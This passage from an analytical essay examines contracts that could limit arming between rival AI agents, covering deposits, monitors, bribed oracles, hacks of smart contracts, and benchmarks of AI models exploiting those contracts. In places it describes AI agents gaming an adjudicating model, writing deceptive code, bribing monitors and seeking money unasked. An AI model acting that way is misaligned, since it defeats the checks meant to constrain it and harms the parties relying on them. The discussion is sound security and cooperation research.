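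An adjudicator could add the new weapon to the list even if A objects. In the contracts Ciliberto and colleagues propose, the parties can appoint an "expert" for questions that no formula can answer. The expert is a procedure they fix at signing, such as a specific AI model and prompt, and its verdict counts as true under the contract. In the travel contract, the expert rates hotels from photos and reviews. The system records each rating, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one.

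In an arms agreement, such an expert could decide whether a new tool is a weapon. Suppose it recognises 90% of new weapons, mistakes a harmless tool for a weapon 10% of the time, and every tool is reported to it. The earlier formula, 50/(q − f), then gives a deposit of 62.5 as enough to deter cheating. Even this imperfect expert is better than a fixed list, under which no deposit would deter an agent from using a new weapon, because the agent would never lose its deposit. But the agents would depend on a judgement that they can't fully predict. An agent with its own copy of the model could also privately test different descriptions of a weapon until the model accepted one.

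Holden and Malani consider whether participants in a blockchain network could act as adjudicators. They note that investigating a dispute costs more than checking a payment, and that the participants may not be qualified, though juries may not be either. They also suggest sets of default rules that parties can adopt by reference, much as photographers use Creative Commons licences. A shared list of forbidden weapons would spare each pair of agents from writing its own, but whoever maintained it would have considerable power over the agents.

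The agents could also set an expiry date and negotiate a new agreement when the old one ends, which would let them update the list without giving anyone else authority over it. However, they would have a reason to arm before the expiry date, just as they might before signing, and they might go to war when the pact expired. In the earlier example where half the resource survives a war, the agents fight if six or more periods remain. If the resource lasts ten periods and the pact expires after three, seven remain, and they fight. If it expires after six, they make short deals for the remaining four periods, but each buys 125 guns in the process.

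The agents could avoid this deadline by having the pact continue until both choose to end it. But then either agent could keep an outdated list in force, and the one with the best unlisted weapon would have the most reason to do so.

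## Attacks on the enforcing code

An agent that wants to escape a contract can attack the system that enforces it instead of attacking its rival. It could look for a flaw in the code, bribe the oracle, tamper with the hardware that verifies the agents, or take over the ledger. The arms race may therefore continue with the enforcing system as the new target, depending on how hard that system is to break and how much an attacker gains by breaking it.

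### The enforcer as a target

Suppose an attacker stands to gain H by breaking the enforcer, succeeds with probability s and pays C to try. An attack is worthwhile if

sH > C

An attacker will target whichever part is easiest to break, so flawless code does little good if the oracle's operator would lie for a small bribe.

Larger deposits raise H. An outsider that empties the contract gets both deposits. If one of the two agents hacks the contract, it gains only its rival's deposit, since it could expect to get most of its own back anyway, but it can then arm without penalty and win the prize. The table uses the deposits calculated earlier for q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, and assumes that forfeited money is destroyed and that the rival notices the attack too late to arm. The last row is for agents that place the prize itself in escrow and split it equally. The last column shows the pair's total gain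 over ordinary arming, which is also the most they could spend on protecting the contract before they would do better without it.

| Agreement | Outsider can take | One agent gains by breaking it | Most the pair can spend on protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arms, deposits of 125 | 250 | 187.5 | 25 |
| 1 gun each, deposits of 80 | 160 | 120 | 32 |
| 4 guns each, deposits of 45 | 90 | 67.5 | 33 |
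| 16 guns each, deposits of 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 17 |
| Prize in escrow, no deposits | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Under a complete ban backed by deposits, the agents have at most 25 to spend on protecting a contract that holds 250. That may be enough, because good security costs far less than what it protects. But the agents have more to spend and less to protect if they keep a few guns, or if the contract can hold the prize.

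The easiest way to attack a code-enforced agreement is often through systems outside the blockchain. A theft from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, affected assets worth about $6.3 billion in October 2026. According to The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), the preliminary investigation traced the attack to one engineer's laptop. The attacker didn't need to steal the private keys, the secret numbers that authorise payments, because Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals. The blockchain worked as designed, and there is no evidence that the attacker used AI. A rival could similarly hijack an AI agent that can sign payments, without attacking the contract itself.

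Some infrastructure for AI agents is very cheap to attack. ERC-8004 is a standard for blockchain registries that record agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. An updated count by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, found 530,266 registrations on 1 September 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) puts the cost of an attack in this system at $0.0027 and compares it with the payments traceable to each agent to count the agents worth attacking. Untraced payments would add to the value at stake, so the true number is at least as high as that count. Such a registry would be a poor basis for deciding who loses a deposit of 125.

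### How well AI agents exploit smart contracts

Researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood on a given day and measure what an attacker would have stolen, without touching anyone's money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in late 2025, in a project with the AI company Anthropic. Their test set, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models exploited 207 of these contracts between them.

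The models may have read about the older thefts in training. Among contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 (56%) and took up to a simulated $4.6 million. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated this test with 12 contracts whose thefts were reported after 1 January 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, given eight attempts at each, exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million.

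Someone had already broken every one of these contracts, so the success rates don't show how likely a new contract is to have a flaw. Xiao and colleagues also ran two of the models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two flaws for a total of $3,476, which is $1.22 per contract scanned or $1,738 per flaw. Exploiting the flaws would have brought in an average of $1,847 each. If an arms contract were as likely to have a flaw as these were, and a thief could take everything in it, scanning it would be worthwhile for the thief once it held more than $1,738. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

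The amount stolen depended mainly on how much a contract held, and Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation with code complexity. Reusing code also increases the damage. In one case, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by also attacking other places with the same flaw. If a thousand pairs of agents adopt the same arms contract, they can share the work of checking it, but one flaw could expose all their deposits to theft.

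OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports similarly rapid progress on a test built from 117 serious flaws that auditors had found. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% at draining funds, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. That part of the test was small, with 24 flaws at launch, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found at least four flaws labelled serious that an attacker couldn't exploit in practice.

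The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), which tested agents on 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, when all the tested models had already been released. The best agent spotted 65% of the flaws, but in 110 attempts no agent completed a profitable attack. These agents had to collect the state of the blockchain and prepare their own funds, whereas SCONE-bench supplies the contract's code and a large starting balance. The models were also older than Mythos Preview, but that can't fully explain the failures, because the still older Opus 4.5 had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench. The conditions an agent works under therefore seem to matter a great deal, and an agent preparing to attack a particular rival's contract could arrange good ones.

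*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI agents attack and repair contracts. The researchers told the agents which function in each contract was flawed and what kind of flaw it had. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.5, made on average 44% of what the original thieves had made, at a cost of $2.39 per contract. In a separate test, it repaired only 23% of the contracts. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in the full collection were designed to allow changes after launch, so most couldn't be repaired once deployed.

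An arms contract could be much simpler than the exchanges and lending schemes in these tests, which would make it harder to break. But the models are still improving. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its newest models match or exceed Claude Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests.

### Giving agents money and contracts

To post a deposit on a ledger, an agent needs a wallet, and it can use the same wallet to buy arms. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, argue that such access creates dangers that a bank account doesn't. They call these dangers autonomy, anonymity and automaticity, and trace them to four properties of blockchains:

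- Nobody can halt payments without controlling most of the computers that run the ledger.
- Nobody can alter a contract after its launch.
- Accounts don't carry their owners' real names.
- Contracts can guarantee payment between parties that don't trust each other.

They also point out that money helps with almost any goal, so an agent may seek it even if nobody asked it to.

Some of the properties that an arms agreement relies on also expose it to attack. A contract that nobody can alter prevents hold-up, but it also keeps any flaw in place. An agent could use guaranteed payment, which the agreement needs for deposits, to offer a bribe. It could publish a contract that pays anyone who corrupts the oracle, and the person who did so wouldn't have to trust the agent to pay. Allen and colleagues list rogue smart contracts among the dangers of combining AI agents with cryptocurrency. A thief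 can also empty the contract from a new, anonymous account, so the victim may never learn whether the thief was its rival.

Marino and Juels call for research on kill switches for smart contracts. With a kill switch, someone could stop a theft from an arms contract before the money was gone. But whoever held the switch could also release a cheat from its penalty, and would become another target for bribery. If using the switch required both agents' consent, an agent that was stealing from the contract could refuse.

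### The DAO theft

In 2016, the people who run Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, showed that they could reverse a theft. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Investors had put in ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million at the time. In June, someone used a flaw in the fund's code to move out about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from spending the money for several weeks.

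During that time, Ethereum's developers and users argued about what to do. Opponents of intervention said the code was the agreement and the attacker had only done what it allowed. In July, the developers released new software that moved the ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted it. A minority refused and continued the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, which never reversed the theft.

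A ledger consists of whatever its operators agree to record, so no program running on it can stop them from changing an arms contract. An agent that stood to forfeit a large deposit might try to persuade or bribe them to do so, or a government might order them to. If the ledger split, each branch would have its own copy of the contract and the deposits, and the two copies could produce different verdicts.

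Reversals as large as this one are rare, and The DAO held about a seventh of all ether. The operators are unlikely to rescue two agents with 250 at stake, or to interfere with their agreement. Interference is a more serious risk for states or large companies, whose deposits might be big enough to prompt a dispute over changing the ledger.

Individual assets can have their own controllers too. The companies that issue the main stablecoins, tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency, can block particular accounts. Marino and Juels write that nobody can freeze an account on a blockchain, but about $3 billion of the assets in the Binance theft is now frozen, including more than $2.3 billion in stablecoins. A deposit in stablecoins holds its value better than one in ether, but both agents have to trust the issuer.

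### What a ledger can't protect

A smart contract can reassign assets that exist on its own ledger, because everyone who uses the ledger accepts its record of who owns them. The contract can therefore enforce an equal split of a prize held in escrow if the prize consists of such assets. If the prize is a data centre, the contract can record that each agent owns half, but it can't physically keep anyone out of the building. It also can't stop an agent from drawing more than its share of electricity, or from using data it has already copied.

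For assets outside the ledger, the contract can only make seizure expensive. If an agent seizes another agent's whole data centre, the contract can pay the attacker's forfeited deposit to the victim, but it can't return the machines. No sum of money can replace them if the victim needs them to defend what it has left, or if it needs them to keep running and so can't spend the money without them.

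Force outside the ledger can also produce valid transactions on it. If an agent keeps its private key on its own machine, a rival that captures the machine can claim the agent's deposit when the contract returns it. The contract accepts the rival's request because it is signed with the agent's key. Deposits of 125 therefore raise the value of a successful attack on the machine from 100 to 225, so a deposit meant to discourage arming more than doubles the prize. The agents can avoid this by having deposits returned to keys that their owners keep offline, in a "cold wallet". Binance used wallets connected to the internet because they are faster. An agent needs a fast wallet for its daily business, but not for a deposit that stays locked until the agreement ends.

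A contract can protect computing power better if the provider cooperates. For example, a cloud company could rent machines only to whoever holds a certain token, and a contract could hold that token. Neither agent could then take the machines by attacking the other. But the company controls the machines and could ignore the token, so the agents rely on the company and on the courts and police that protect its buildings.

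### Defences and their limits

The agents can check the code for flaws before they deposit anything. *Neuroforger* (2026) describes a method in which the user formally specifies what a contract must never do, and a language model searches for a way to make the contract do it. A separate check confirms any violation the model finds. If the search finds no violation, that doesn't prove that none exists. Full formal verification proves only that the code meets its specification, and the people who write the specification can forget something too.

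An arms contract would be easier to verify if it were a short program, like the Airlock's proof checker, with only a few rules for taking in, holding and paying out deposits. In SCONE-bench, a contract's complexity didn't correlate with how much an exploit took. Because every contract in that set had a flaw, this suggests only that a simple contract, once broken, loses as much as a complicated one, and doesn't show whether simple contracts are less likely to have flaws. A short contract would also depend on the ledger's software, the oracle and the agents' keys.

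AI can help audit code as well as steal. Shen and colleagues conclude that AI agents make continuous security auditing affordable. At a few dollars per scan, two agents could check their contract every day. But each has a reason to hide any flaw it finds. Under a complete ban, an agent gains 187.5 by exploiting a usable flaw, so a reward for reporting flaws would have to be at least that large to be sure of working. Outside auditors are more likely to report what they find, though they could also sell it.

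Another possible defense is to hide the code from attackers. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) tests arranging contracts so that AI models struggle to trace which code does what. Across 387 cases and three models, the share of correct findings fell from 23.5% to 6.6%. This may stop outside attackers, but the most likely attacker is the rival, which won't sign a contract it can't read.

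The contract can make bribery more expensive by acting on the majority view of several oracles. Suppose it pays a forfeited deposit to the other agent, and one agent bribes enough oracles to hide its own arming and falsely report that its rival armed. That agent gains 50 from the prize and 125 from the rival's deposit, or 175 in total. With a single oracle, any bribe below 175 is profitable. With five, the agent has to bribe three, so the agreement is safe if each oracle would refuse anything below about 58. This assumes that the oracles don't share a source or an AI model, so the agent has to corrupt each one separately.

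Delayed withdrawals limit what a thief can take before someone notices. If a contract holding 250 pays out at most 10 a day, and someone can stop it within two days, a thief gets no more than 20. The DAO's waiting period gave Ethereum's operators time to intervene. A delay protects the deposits but not the prize, because an agent that disables the penalty for a single day may seize the data centre in that time. An attack that only freezes the contract also traps the attacker's own deposit of 125, which is more than the 50 it gains by cheating.

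Finally, the agents can cap the amount any one contract holds. If they spread 250 evenly over five contracts with different code, a thief has to find five flaws to take it all, and each flaw yields only 50. The agents then have to check five programs instead of one. Returning deposits in stages also leaves less to steal as attackers become more capable, which is useful because a contract that nobody can alter has to withstand later AI models as well as those that checked it. If two agents each deposited 1,000 for a ten-period agreement, the escrow would start at 2,000 and end at 200.

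## Experiments with contracts between artificial agents

Even a contract that nobody can hack helps only if the agents propose it, sign it and respond sensibly to its terms. Researchers have used simple games to test whether artificial agents do this, first with agents that learn by trial and error and later with language models. Most of these games involve the same kind of dilemma as the arming contest.

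### Payments for good behaviour

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, gave contracts to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns which actions bring the most. When several agents learn side by side and each cares only about its own reward, they often settle into behaviour that hurts them all. A contract changes their rewards in three steps:

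1. One agent proposes payments between the agents that depend on what each of them does.
2. The other agents accept or reject the proposal, and a single rejection stops it.
3. If they all accept, each agent can still take any action it likes, but the software adds the payments to its reward or subtracts them.

In the two-choice arming game, for example, the contract could make an armed agent pay its rival 30. If both agents arm, the payments cancel out.

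| | Rival holds 0 | Rival holds 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds 0 | 50, 50 | 30, 45 |
| Agent holds 25 | 45, 30 | 25, 25 |

Staying unarmed now nets an agent 5 more than arming, whatever its rival does. Any payment above 25 has this effect.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if such contracts can attach large enough payments to any action in any situation, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest total reward possible. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, so none relies on an empty threat. The proof uses a fine as large as everything an agent could earn in the whole game. The theorem is stronger than the results on binding rules and programs, which show only that good equilibria exist alongside bad ones.

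The theorem does not guarantee a fair split. The agent that makes the proposal can keep the entire gain, because the others will accept anything that leaves them no worse off than having no contract. In the arming game, agent A could add a signing fee of 25 to the contract. B would then net 25, the same as in the arms race, and A would net 75. Letting both agents make proposals doesn't solve this problem, because the theorem can fail when an agent uses its own proposal to improve what it would get by rejecting the other's. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who want fair outcomes limit the size of the payments, though this may reduce the total payoff.

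The experiments tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. The baselines were agents trained separately, agents that could give each other rewards without any commitment, and a single controller trained to choose everyone's actions for the common good. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward in groups of every size, while agents trained separately and agents that could only give each other rewards ended up defecting.

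The more complex games were harder tests of the contracts. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and the contract pays for each piece of waste removed. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where few are left, and the contract fines agents that pick those apples. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind slow cars, and it loses 100 for every moment of delay while each car loses only 1. The cars would only lose by making way without payment, so the contract lets the ambulance pay them to hold back.

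Ordinary training often failed in Harvest and Cleanup because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues trained the agents in two stages. The agents first played under randomly chosen contracts to learn what each was worth to them, then learned which ones to propose and accept. With this method, the agents did at least as well as the single controller in almost every version of the three complex games. In Harvest with two agents, separate training did best, because the agents had so much room that they hardly got in each other's way.

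Two rivals could not safely learn about arms agreements in this way, because one of them might lose everything in a single bad trial. They would have to practise in a simulation that reproduces the ways a real rival might cheat.

### Language models in four dilemmas

Language models can read a contract they have never seen before, so they don't need this kind of training. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts with other ways of getting such models to cooperate. They used five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played every game three times, which required more than 50,000 decisions.

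One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma. In a public goods game, three players decided how much to put into a shared pot that grew by half before they divided it equally. In a trust game, one player decided whether to hand over more money and the other decided whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers set prices and the one with the lower price earned more, so each had a reason to keep undercutting the other until prices reached the minimum.

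Tewolde and colleagues added one of these mechanisms at a time:

- **Repetition:** The same players keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and they see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players meet new partners each round and see their partners' records. In an extended version, they also see the records of their partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** A player can let a program decide for it, and everyone knows the program's full plan in advance. The program can cooperate for everyone if all players delegate to it, and otherwise defect on behalf of those who did.
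- **Contracts:** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions, and the contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it.

For mediation and contracts, each model drafted a proposal, the models voted, and only the winning proposal went forward.

The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. A score of 0% is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The third column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 point if both defect and 2 if both cooperate.

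| Mechanism | Gain achieved with all models equally common | Gain achieved after better earners spread | Average points in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 1.10 |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | 1.77 |
| Reputation | 32% | not measured | 1.41 |
| Extended reputation | 23% | not measured | 1.36 |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% | 1.83 |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% | 1.84 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games and earned the least.

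Contracts had their clearest lead in the public goods game, where they averaged 1.44 points out of a possible 1.5, compared with 1.24 for mediation. But in the trust game, repetition did best, with 9.3 points out of 10 compared with 8.7 for contracts.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, so the differences must come from how well the models used them. With contracts and mediation, one good proposal is enough for the whole group. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's vote 70–90% of the time, and the models accepted the winning contracts even more often. Cooperating was then an easy choice, since 94% of the proposed contracts in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma made it at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

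Mediation came second mainly because GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. That gap closed once the models that earned more became more common. Repetition and reputation are harder because each model has to judge in every round, from past behaviour, whom to trust. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. People may handle reputation better. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which people tended to be more generous when they could expect a return only from third parties than when they dealt with the same person again.

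As a way to limit arming, contracts have less of an advantage in these results than the table first suggests. Among the models that survived the simulation, repetition worked nearly as well and required no enforcement. But repetition does not help rivals that meet only once, or an agent that a single attack would eliminate.

Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. On average, Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the gain that full cooperation would have brought it, while Claude earned 56% and GPT-4o 45%. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Its score varied a lot between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues attribute the low average to Claude being too nice to models that occasionally defected. Still, the result shows that a contract can raise the total while leaving one signatory worse off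 than it would be without a contract. An owner whose agent negotiates over arms has to consider that risk as well as cheating.

### Why one-sided promises of payment can fail

The contracts in *CoopEval* need everyone's consent, partly because of a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Jackson and Wilkie showed that promises of side payments don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each player makes them without the other's agreement.

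A variant of the arming game illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a fight between two armed agents destroys a fifth of the prize, so each nets 15 instead of 25. Agent A can promise B slightly more than 15 for staying unarmed. B stays unarmed, because arming would bring it only 15. A then arms, takes the whole prize and nets almost 60, compared with 50 if both had disarmed.

B can do the same to A. Neither can prevent this by promising payments of its own, because the other can cancel them by promising to return the money. Each agent can therefore secure almost 60, but the prize is only 100, so no pair of one-sided promises will keep both unarmed. In the original example, where fighting destroys nothing, A would have to pay B 25 and would net only 50, so it would have no reason to prefer the bribe to disarmament.

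Later researchers have had the players build up payments in small steps, or made payments take effect only once everyone has accepted them, so neither agent can cancel the payments on its own.

### Formal terms and plain language

In *CoopEval*, a contract has to cover only a few possible actions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called CT-Bench, in which agents also have to plan a route. Two players cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares, and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and otherwise gets nothing.

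In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but they can break these promises later. Wyse and colleagues then let them negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

- A **formal trading contract** lists the squares that each player will pay for. Software makes the payments automatically, and a player that runs out of the chips it owes scores zero.
- A **plain-language trading contract** consists of the negotiation itself. Before each move, another language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
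- A **points contract** transfers up to 20 points from a player that reaches the goal to the other player.

Six language models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards, in most cases once per board. Without contracts, both players reached the goal in 60% of games, and players failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models, though some players who failed to pay had run out of chips. The reliability of an AI agent's promises may therefore depend heavily on the underlying model.

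Formal trading contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The wording mattered most on boards where each player needed two chips from the other. There, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a formal one and 46% with a plain-language one.

Under both plain-language and formal contracts, the players agreed to pay for about 2.6 squares per game, but they needed four between them, so they still had to make further deals during play. They proposed three such deals per game with formal contracts and only 1.4 with plain-language ones. When a model turned down a deal, the stated reason was that the contract already covered what it needed 94% of the time under plain-language contracts and 74% under formal ones, although the contracts were usually insufficient. An incomplete arms agreement could do similar harm if the agents treat it as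 complete and stop negotiating over the weapons it leaves out.

### When one side is stronger

Half of the boards in CT-Bench were asymmetric, meaning one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed its help. These boards most resemble a negotiation between a well-armed agent and a weak one. Without a contract, no model found a deal on any of them that left both players better off than if they had not interacted.

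Such deals exist. Suppose the stronger player can finish alone by a shortest route, which leaves it with ten chips and 70 points, and the weaker player needs one of those chips. The stronger player loses 5 points by giving up the chip. If the weaker player gives it 10 points in return after finishing, the stronger player ends up with 75 points and the weaker one with 65 instead of nothing.

Formal trading contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68%, but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't work out a new route and a favourable contract at the same time, so they defaulted to balanced terms. In 49% of the trading contracts on these boards, each player paid for the same number of squares. Points contracts were much less balanced, and on 39% of the boards only one player received any points from the other.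 Stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained an average of 7.4 points from the contract.

The weaker agents in these experiments did well partly because their opponents negotiated badly. The stronger models of 2026 may be better at finding deals that help both sides, but also at recognizing when they don't need a deal. A well-armed agent that understands its position will refuse an arms agreement that helps only its rival.

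### Programs written by language models

Program equilibrium requires agents to understand each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests this ability in language models, using 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model reads each program and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and strategy names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models did worse with programs that make random choices.

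In the arming game with two choices, 88% accuracy might be enough. Suppose each agent stays unarmed if it judges the other's program to be peaceful, and is wrong 12% of the time whether or not the program is peaceful. An agent that always arms would then find its rival unarmed 12% of the time and net 31 on average. Two agents that follow this rule sometimes arm by mistake, but each still nets about 47. But those 239 programs weren't written to fool a language model. An agent that wanted to arm would look for code that its rival misreads every time.

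In another experiment, copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Over ten rounds, each copy rewrote its program after seeing its opponent's previous one. Some copies had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the copies with instructions to deceive regularly wrote code meant to mislead, and doing so did not give them a substantial advantage over their opponents.

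The long-run results depended on the game. In a simulation where successful types spread, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were each stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both other types. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and relied more on past behaviour later. Two rivals that meet only once would have no past behaviour to go by, so they would depend entirely on reading each other's code, which these agents largely stopped doing in later rounds.

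### People who pay to avoid conflict

Economists have tested side payments in games where people spend money on conflict, which is closer to arming than a prisoner's dilemma is. In Kimbrough and Sheremeta's *Make him an offer he can't refuse* (2010), one person could offer another a payment to settle a dispute before it became a costly conflict. They published the experiment in 2013 as *Side-payments and the costs of conflict*.

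If such offers are binding, theory predicts that the one making the offer will get most of the gain. In the running example, an agent that can make one binding offer would give its rival slightly more than 25, the rival's net from the arms race, and keep almost 75. If offers are not binding, theory predicts that nobody will make any, because the recipient should always take the money and then fight anyway (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2014, *Why can’t we be friends?*).

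Binding offers reduced conflict, but people offered more than the theory predicted, and 30% of those who received a binding offer rejected it. If the agents in the running example also rejected 30% of offers and disarmed after the rest, together they would net 85 on average, compared with 100 under full disarmament and 50 in the arms race.

Non-binding offers also helped, but less. With binding offers, 98% of the savings came from avoided conflicts. With non-binding offers, 49% came from avoided conflicts and 51% from lower spending on conflict. So people spent less on fighting even when nothing enforced the peace, which the economists' argument against contracts does not predict. Expecting the same of AI agents would be risky, because most of the models in *CoopEval* showed almost no spontaneous goodwill when instructed to maximise their own points. However, none of those models could offer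 a payment without a binding contract.

### How close these games come to arming

None of the four studies of artificial agents has the agents choose how much to spend on arms, and the games leave out most of what makes arms agreements hard. In *Get It in Writing*, the contract changes an agent's reward directly, so an agent cannot break it, hide money from it or attack it. The contracts in *CoopEval* also change the points directly, and the experimenters know every action. CT-Bench comes closer to a real dispute when a language model must interpret plain-language terms, but all of both players' moves are still visible.

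Imperfect monitoring would require a much larger payment. In the arming game with two choices, a payment of just over 25 from an armed agent to its rival was enough to make disarmament the better choice. If a monitor catches half of violations and wrongly reports 10% of honest agents, the payment has to be at least 25/(0.5 − 0.1), or 62.5.

The theorem in *Get It in Writing* also applies to contracts based only on the results of actions, as long as those results show which agent deviated. This condition might hold if a data centre changed hands after a visible attack, but it wouldn't hold if a password were stolen without a trace, because there would be no way to determine which of several agents to fine.

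The experimenters also chose the subject of the contracts in advance. In Harvest, they defined overharvesting as picking an apple with fewer than four others within a distance of five, and the agents negotiated only the size of the fine. They could do this because they had designed the game and knew every way to misbehave in it. Two rivals limiting their arms would need a similar definition for weapons that nobody has invented yet.

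One way around the problem is a contract that shares the agents' rewards, which can be enforced without knowing how they obtained them. Willis and colleagues study agents that commit in advance to give each other a fixed share of their future rewards, and they calculate the smallest share that makes cooperation the best choice. In the arming game with two choices, that share is one third. An agent that arms against an unarmed rival then keeps 50 of its 75, which is no more than it would get by staying unarmed. If the agents can buy any number of guns, sharing a third only reduces arming from 25 to 12.5 each. Only an equal split removes the motive to arm, as it does for a prize in escrow. Without escrow, enforcing such a contract still requires collecting the shared portion from the winner.

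Researchers could test arms agreements more directly with the tools they already have. They could give each agent money to spend on guns, decide the winner with a contest success function, and add a monitor with known error rates. If the monitor has the error rates above and the contract destroys forfeited money, agents that calculate correctly should disarm when the deposit is above the 125 calculated earlier and cheat when it is below. The researchers could then add a weapon that the contract doesn't list, or let the agents bribe the monitor, and measure how much the agents still disarm.
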